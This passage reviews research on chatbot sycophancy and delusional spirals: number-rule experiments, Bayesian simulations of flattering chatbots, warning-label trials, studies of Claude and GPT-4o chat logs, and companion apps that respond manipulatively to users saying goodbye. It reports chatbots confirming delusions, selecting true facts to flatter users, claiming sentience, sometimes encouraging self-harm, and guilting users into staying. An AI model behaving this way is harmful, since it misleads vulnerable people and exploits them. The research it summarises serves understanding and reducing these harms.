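Batista and Griffiths also prove that, on average, such a conversation brings a group of users no closer to the truth. In their model, people suggest a rule with the same probability that they assign to it. Of 100 users who think the narrow rule is 10 per cent likely, ten suggest it and get a triple that fits it. The other 90 suggest the true rule and get a triple drawn from all 200 that fit that rule, and about nine of these triples also fit the narrow rule. The 19 users whose triples fit the narrow rule now think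 it is 53 per cent likely, while the other 81 rule it out, so the average is still 10 per cent. If they all keep talking, about ten of the 100 will end up certain of the wrong rule. Almost none would if the chatbot drew its examples from the true rule whatever they suggested.

### The number task with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who played a similar game with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, wrote down a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They did the same for two more triples, which the chatbot supplied after reading their guess. Some people got triples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for "increases by 2". Others got triples that broke it, such as 2, 8, 14. A third group got triples from a fixed list of random even numbers, and a fourth used the ordinary chatbot, which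 ran the game without instructions on how to choose triples.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence between first and last guess |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Its users became slightly more confident, although about 94 per cent of them were wrong. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often, a difference far too large to be chance. People who saw triples that fitted their guess and people who saw triples that broke it clearly differed in confidence, but the difference in how often they found the rule could be chance.

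About 16 per cent of the people who saw random triples left before giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Some may have given up because the game was frustrating. Even if everyone who left the random group had failed, that group would still have done much better than the others.

Batista and Griffiths told a fifth version of the chatbot to praise people's thinking enthusiastically, without telling it which triples to show. Of its users, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so praise did no obvious harm beyond that of the ordinary chatbot. This fits the earlier evidence that one-sided facts change people's beliefs more than validation does.

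Some participants were presumably prone to confirmation bias, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups. The differences between groups therefore came from the triples. Confidence also fell by more than half of the scale among those who saw random triples, so people weren't clinging to their guesses.

Number triples chosen to disprove a guess were about half as useful as random ones. A triple like 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but may suggest another wrong rule, such as numbers that rise in equal steps. If this holds more widely, a chatbot that always disagrees is a worse remedy for sycophancy than one whose evidence doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

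The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the ordinary chatbot made people worse at the task than they would have been alone. There may also be a harmless explanation for the ordinary chatbot's choices. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may treat a guess as a request to check it and then supply examples that fit, though the user is misled either way. The number game also had low stakes, and people may respond differently when the subject is politics or their own lives.

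### A hundred rounds of conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a longer conversation. Reports of people who became deluded while using chatbots prompted their work. Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out completely undecided. Each round has four steps:

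1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so and a 30 per cent chance that she voices doubts.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. When it is impartial, it picks one of the facts at random and reports it honestly. When it is sycophantic, it makes whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the claim is false.
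4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each claim changes her odds by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. She becomes over 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once the claims for it outnumber the claims against it by 12, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if she reached 99 per cent within 100 rounds. They varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always in steps of 10 percentage points, and simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate.

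The user reached that point in less than 1 per cent of conversations with an impartial chatbot, through an unlucky run of facts, and in half of conversations with one that was always sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot's claims depended only on what she had said, so an opinion she first voiced at random could grow into a conviction. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic 10 per cent of the time misled her more often than an impartial one.

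Chandra and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that made random claims, true or false, as often as the first one flattered. The random chatbot also misled users, but less often at every rate. So false claims account for some of the harm, but the feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's next claim accounts for more. The simulated flattering chatbot isn't designed to convince users of anything, and misleads them just by supporting whatever they said last.

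### How true facts can mislead

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by limiting the chatbot to true facts, though it still chose which one to mention.

Suppose vaccines are safe but the user says she doubts it. The chatbot can support her doubts unless both of its facts point towards safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time. So 64 per cent of its replies support her doubts, although only 40 per cent of the facts do. If she instead says that vaccines are safe, 84 per cent of its replies agree.

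While she is undecided, she voices both opinions equally often, so the two kinds of slant cancel out. On average, 40 per cent of the replies then point towards danger, the same share as among the facts. But if a few unlucky replies make her more doubtful about vaccines, she voices doubts more often and hears more to support them. Once she is more than about 71 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, most replies point that way, and talking longer tends to make her more wrong.

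In the simulations, this chatbot misled users less often than the one that could lie, but more often than an impartial one. By a rough calculation from the figures above, it would mislead about 15 per cent of users if it were always sycophantic, compared with 50 per cent for the one that could lie.

That estimate may be too low for real chatbots, because the simulated one had only two facts to choose from. With ten facts, the chance that at least one would support the user's doubts is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4 per cent. A chatbot that can search the web has many more facts to choose from, so it could agree with nearly anything without saying anything false. Costello and colleagues' accuracy rule had the same problem, since GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories with mostly true claims.

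### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then uses the replies to estimate both the rate and the answer to her original question. If the chatbot almost always agrees with her, she notices, discounts what it tells her and remains nearly undecided.

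Informed users were misled far less often than the others. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the chart's scale goes up to only 1.5 per cent for informed users, compared with 60 per cent for the others. When the rate of sycophancy was between 10 and 50 per cent, informed users were still misled more often than they would have been by an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, the sycophancy became easier to detect. Selected true facts were harder to recognise as sycophancy than invented ones, so the factual chatbot was more dangerous to informed users than the one that invented facts.

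Chandra and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns will probably not eliminate the problem. They compare it to a classic result in economics, in which a prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing how to gather evidence, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. But the remaining errors are rare, because someone who understands how her evidence might have been selected, and who waits until she is 99 per cent sure, should on average be wrong at most about once in a hundred times. The model therefore supports warnings more strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests. Chandra and colleagues argue, however, that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, since even 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

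In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model and got a similar result. Informing users cut the share who were deluded from roughly 45 per cent to almost zero. He then had each user talk to another person, who knew nothing about the chatbot and took the user to be an ordinary honest source. After ten rounds with a user of a fully sycophantic chatbot, the listener's beliefs had changed by about 10 per cent. Informed users affected their listeners 85 to 95 per cent as much as uninformed ones did. His explanation is that an informed user's slightly biased views sound moderate, so nobody thinks to question them.

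A less alarming explanation is that the listener has missed out on knowledge rather than been misled. Konigsberg measures how far the listener's beliefs differ from what they would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot, learned the truth and passed some of it on. An informed user who sensibly ignores a sycophantic chatbot learns little, so she has little to pass on. Konigsberg counts the listener's missing knowledge in the same way as a false belief.

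Warnings have helped real people less than simulated ones. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and see it as less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

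The warnings could still have a small benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. They estimated that the warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, with margins of error that reached about 0.2. Everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

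Still, the result differs from the model, in which a simulated user who learns that a chatbot is unreliable automatically gives less weight to its claims. Real people lowered their opinion of the chatbot but largely kept the conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a warning applies to others without applying it to themselves, or that feeling understood may influence them regardless of how they rate the source. People may also have judged the chatbot's reasons on their merits, since an argument that you were right to be angry may seem just as good after you learn that the chatbot flatters its users.

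More specific warnings may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics, and found that it significantly reduced how far users' beliefs moved. The chatbot had a hidden incentive, so the result may not carry over to one that merely agrees with its users. Still, the interface helped people identify which replies to distrust, which a general warning does not do.

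### What the models leave out

Both papers show that a chatbot can mislead someone who has no confirmation bias. However, most of the harm in the simulations falls on a user who is certain that the chatbot is impartial. Nothing it does can change her mind, even if it agrees with her a hundred times in a row. Whether she reasons well is debatable, because she handles the evidence perfectly but never questions where it comes from.

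Real people seem to vary in this respect. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which people had to estimate something from evidence that reached them selectively. Most either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it fully. If chatbot users are similar, the simulations of uninformed and informed users may each describe some of them, and an average would describe hardly anyone. The paper also argues that people are less likely to overlook selection when something reminds them of it, and an ordinary chat window contains few such reminders.

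Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. This is true of errors in reasoning, but people can also resist for bad reasons. A stubborn person who barely changes her mind whatever she hears would be safer with a sycophantic chatbot than the ideal user would be, though she would learn less from an honest one.

The simulated users also hear only from the chatbot. How much outside evidence would help depends on the question. In the number example, one triple outside the narrow rule would reduce the user's confidence from 99 per cent to zero. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, one contrary fact would reduce it only from 99 to 98.5 per cent. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which uses a separate mathematical model of such spirals, finds that outside evidence can restore an accurate belief if it is strong and authentic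 enough to overcome the feedback. Someone who talks to friends or reads the news may get enough of this evidence before she is very sure of anything.

In both models, the user also treats every reply as new information. Real users often know the supporting arguments already, which may be why the mildly sycophantic chatbot tested by Conlon and Schwardmann moved people away from their initial leanings. The models seem to fit better when someone asks about an unfamiliar subject, because the supporting facts are then new to her.

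The results also depend on how often real chatbots are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50 to 70 per cent, based on *SycEval*, whose totals also count justified corrections. Batista and Griffiths note that models in that study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither figure is quite equivalent to the sycophancy rate in the simulations, but the lower one would imply far fewer deluded users.

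A fixed rate is also a simplification. The UK AI Security Institute found that models agreed more with users who sounded more certain, so "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe". A hesitant user might therefore get fairly balanced replies at first, but if she became convinced of something false, the chatbot would agree with her more and make it harder for her to correct the mistake. The institute also found less sycophancy on medical questions than on hobbies and relationships, so vaccines may be one of the safer subjects.

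The models don't show that real users lack confirmation bias, or that such bias would make no difference. Chandra and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate the difference. Suppose a user always voices her doubts about vaccines, even while she is undecided, and talks to the chatbot that states only true facts but is always sycophantic. Throughout the conversation, 64 per cent of its replies will support her doubts. By a rough calculation, in more than nine conversations out of ten she would become 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, compared with about 15 per cent of conversations for a user who voices each opinion in proportion to how strongly she believes it.

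## In long real conversations, who leads, the user or the chatbot?

Most experiments on chatbots and belief use conversations of a few minutes, on a subject the researchers chose. Real conversations can go on far longer. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected one that ran to 5,067 messages. Chat logs show who said what first, but not what the user would have come to believe with a different chatbot or none.

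### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest analysis of such records comes mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read the conversations. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales, from "none" to "severe".

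The scale most relevant to belief is "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation gives the user false beliefs. A conversation counts as mild if Claude lets a small factual error pass, and as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. Two other scales cover users who hand over their moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for reality distortion. In 0.048 per cent, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as ending a relationship because of it. The second figure is probably too low, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to mention it. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software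 development.

In the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common pattern was that users looked for validation, Claude gave it, and users built on the answer. Most of these conversations escalated. Claude seldom made things up and mostly endorsed what users already believed. In one group, people who suspected they were under surveillance asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

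A transcript doesn't show whether someone who asks "am I crazy?" hopes to hear that they are right or has real doubts and wants an honest answer, so this may be weaker evidence that users lead than it looks. The word "most" is also based on several layers of summary, because Claude described each conversation, software grouped the descriptions, and Claude then classified the groups.

The evidence on moral judgments is even weaker. Sharma and colleagues report that nearly all users in that category actively asked for Claude's verdict on people or behaviour. But they had defined the category as users delegating their moral judgments, which made this result almost inevitable.

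### What users rated highly

The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief; someone who doesn't realize a belief is false has no reason to complain about it. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, presumably because many of them said in the same conversation that they regretted it.

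OpenAI partly blamed this kind of feedback for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Anthropic's scoring model did not reflect the users' preference to the same degree. When the team used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to artificial prompts, the share of harmful answers changed little, so the model neither favored such answers nor filtered them out.

Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent of rated conversations. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to the new models, partly because the increase was gradual. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise either, because it also appeared within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or better models may have given people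 fewer plain failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the conversations. But the findings are unflattering to the company, and the team published its rating instructions so that others could use them on other chatbots. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's. Because the scale has only four levels, the two could still often have disagreed about whether a case was "moderate" or "severe".

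### Nineteen people who lost touch with reality

Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. One participant took their own life. The researchers got the logs through a survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The 19 usable logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

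The team drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. The model classified 15.5 per cent of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It classified 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or their ideas had grand significance, and 21.2 per cent as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient. More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy (more than 80 per cent, according to the paper's introduction).

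These rates may be too high. The team checked ten randomly chosen messages for each code, or 280 in total. Gemini had applied the relevant code to 49 of them, but a majority of human raters agreed in only 19 of those cases, and found just six that Gemini had missed. The definition of sycophancy was also so broad that summarising what the user had said could count. Ordinary conversations can be full of sycophancy too, as in the feminism experiment, where nobody reported any delusions. Sycophancy alone therefore can't distinguish a delusional spiral from an ordinary conversation.

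The team's summaries of individual cases are more helpful here, because who leads varies from case to case. One user asked a chatbot to confirm supernatural powers, and it agreed. Another came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained physics incorrectly, and decided to notify space agencies. A third grew attached to a character in a screenplay they had been writing and asked the chatbot to play the part.

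The case that is hardest to explain by a search for confirmation is a user who brought counterevidence to the conversation. The user had been discussing whether AI was sentient, and showed the chatbot articles and told it what acquaintances had said. The chatbot dismissed all of it and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

In romantic exchanges, chatbots often followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm: they discouraged these thoughts in 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

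The researchers also found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot claimed sentience, exaggerated its abilities or told users how significant they were. Such messages may keep people talking, but people inclined to have long conversations may also be more likely to bring up love and consciousness.

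A sample like this can show that something happens and what it looks like, but not how often it happens, because the people in it came forward after being harmed and the team left out logs with no sign of delusions. It also includes no one who talked to the same chatbots just as much and stayed well, so it can't show which features of the logs are warning signs. The heaviest user wrote or received 31 per cent of all the messages.

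### Would it have happened anyway?

Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in response to contrary evidence, and delusions have long involved machines. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Later delusions involved radio and television. On one view, chatbots are just the latest machine to appear in delusions, and the people in these logs would have become unwell anyway.

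Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, contrast this with a theory by Dohnány and colleagues, who compare the process to *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In their theory, the user introduces an idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the cycle repeats. The philosopher Lucy Osler similarly describes false beliefs that user and chatbot build together. Morrin and colleagues focus on the chatbot's memory, warmth and agreement, which may affect belief and which developers can adjust.

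These accounts can be reconciled. Mild versions of delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population, and they become a clinical problem when a person is strongly convinced of them, preoccupied by them or distressed by them. A chatbot could therefore make a vulnerable person ill by intensifying an idea they already had, even though they might otherwise have stayed well.

There is still little clinical evidence. Moore and colleagues cite a report by Pierre and colleagues on one patient, and a review of psychiatric notes in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had caused dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The plaintiffs have to prove these claims, and their lawyers choose which parts of a conversation to quote.

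### Measuring who influences whom

Mehta and colleagues tried to test the two theories on logs from 19 people, collected mostly through the same support group. They had a language model mark each message that endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much every such message raised the odds of another. In simplified form, the effect of one message fades like this:

effect after *t* turns = initial strength × exp(−decay rate × *t*)

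The effects of successive messages add up, so frequent delusional messages can have a large combined influence even if each one's effect fades quickly. The effects are measured in log-odds, where adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
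| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted slightly longer. After about two turns it was the stronger of the two, but by then a single delusional message from either side raised the odds of one from the other by only about a fifth.

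The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest cumulative effect, roughly tripling the odds that it would send another delusional message. A chatbot bases each reply on the earlier conversation, including its own replies, and tends to stay consistent with them. So the user seems to trigger the sharp changes, and the chatbot then keeps repeating the idea. This could happen after one bad answer even if the chatbot flattered nobody, although public discussion mostly blames sycophancy.

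In the table, the effects on the user's own beliefs are more evenly balanced. The chatbot's earlier messages had an accumulated effect of 0.38 on the user's next message, and the user's own earlier messages had an effect of 0.39.

The model fitted the data clearly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user, which counts against the idea that the chatbot merely echoed the user. But this shows only that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's. If someone spends an evening talking about telepathy, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in that conversation, and each side's will predict the other's even if neither influences the other. A persistent topic could also make the chatbot look more consistent with itself than it is. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes like this could mislead them, but they considered it unethical to run an experiment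 that deliberately sustained people's delusions.

*DelusionEval* (2026) replaced the chatbot in real conversations. It gave current models 677 excerpts from the chats of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and compared the new replies with the original ones. The current models still showed behaviours typical of such spirals. In each excerpt, an earlier chatbot had already gone along with the user, so this is partly a test of whether a model can recover from another chatbot's mistakes. It can't show what the user would have said next if the model had recovered.

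### When the user tries to leave

Long conversations depend on product design as well as belief. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they benefit when people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye.

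In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations, and in the longest ones the share could exceed half. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app still has time to respond.

The team then audited popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the chatbot's reply. The apps responded manipulatively to 37 per cent of the 1,200 farewells. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others offered something interesting, such as a selfie the chatbot said it had just taken. A few described the chatbot as physically holding the user back.

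In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased people's activity after it by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also noticed the manipulation, and the tactics made them more inclined to abandon the app.

When a user tries to leave and a chatbot replies, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," the reply works against the user's stated wish. This fits the account of manipulation as exploiting a weakness, in this case curiosity or the reluctance to leave while someone is still talking. Neither main explanation of AI influence covers it very well, because the reply is not a superior argument and doesn't confirm anything the user believes.

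De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build these tactics in, but outside auditors can't tell deliberate design from behaviour a model learned in training. The experiments measured how long people stayed, not what they believed afterwards, so the tactics matter for delusions only if longer conversations are themselves harmful.

### How many people are affected?

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, the user figure comes to about 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also estimated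 that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It cautioned that the figures are rough and the groups overlap.

OpenAI's 0.07 per cent and Anthropic's 0.076 per cent measure different things and are close only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, whether or not the user showed such symptoms.

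OpenAI's figure does not show whether ChatGPT causes psychosis or mania. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or manic in a given week. If 0.07 per cent of similar people who never use a chatbot also showed such signs, ChatGPT might not have caused any of the cases. Even if the rate among non-users were half as high, the reason could be that people who are becoming unwell, sleeping badly or living alone use chatbots more often. The estimate does show how many people a chatbot could help or harm, depending on how well it handles such conversations.

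### Telling cause from selection

The most useful missing evidence is logs from a comparison group of people who used the same chatbot just as heavily, on similar subjects, but did not develop delusions. If those logs contained as many claims of sentience and grand significance, such claims would probably matter less than they appear to.

Researchers would also need to know what condition people were in before they started using the chatbot. Moore and colleagues had few formal diagnoses, and an existing illness can look like a new one when the record begins with the first chat. Among Claude users, conversations with people who seemed more vulnerable more often had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, and more often showed signs that such harm had occurred. That could mean chatbots do the most harm to vulnerable people, or that people already in crisis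 bring riskier questions.

The amount of use is just as ambiguous. In Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues analysed, some users compared their reliance on ChatGPT's validation to an addiction. If heavy users have more delusions, the long conversations may have caused them, but someone in a manic episode may also stay up all night typing. Dated records could help if they include signs of illness from outside the chat, such as medical notes or family reports. If the symptoms regularly came before the long conversations, the chatbot would be less likely to have caused the illness, though it could still have made it worse.

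An ethical experiment would have to reduce risk rather than create it. A company could randomly give some users a version that questions implausible claims, drops its earlier mistakes or lets people leave when they say goodbye, then compare their mental health with other users' over several months. OpenAI says that its updated model gives undesirable answers in mental-health conversations 65 to 80 per cent less often than before. OpenAI has the records to check whether signs of psychosis became rarer among comparable users after that change, as they should have if chatbots cause delusions.
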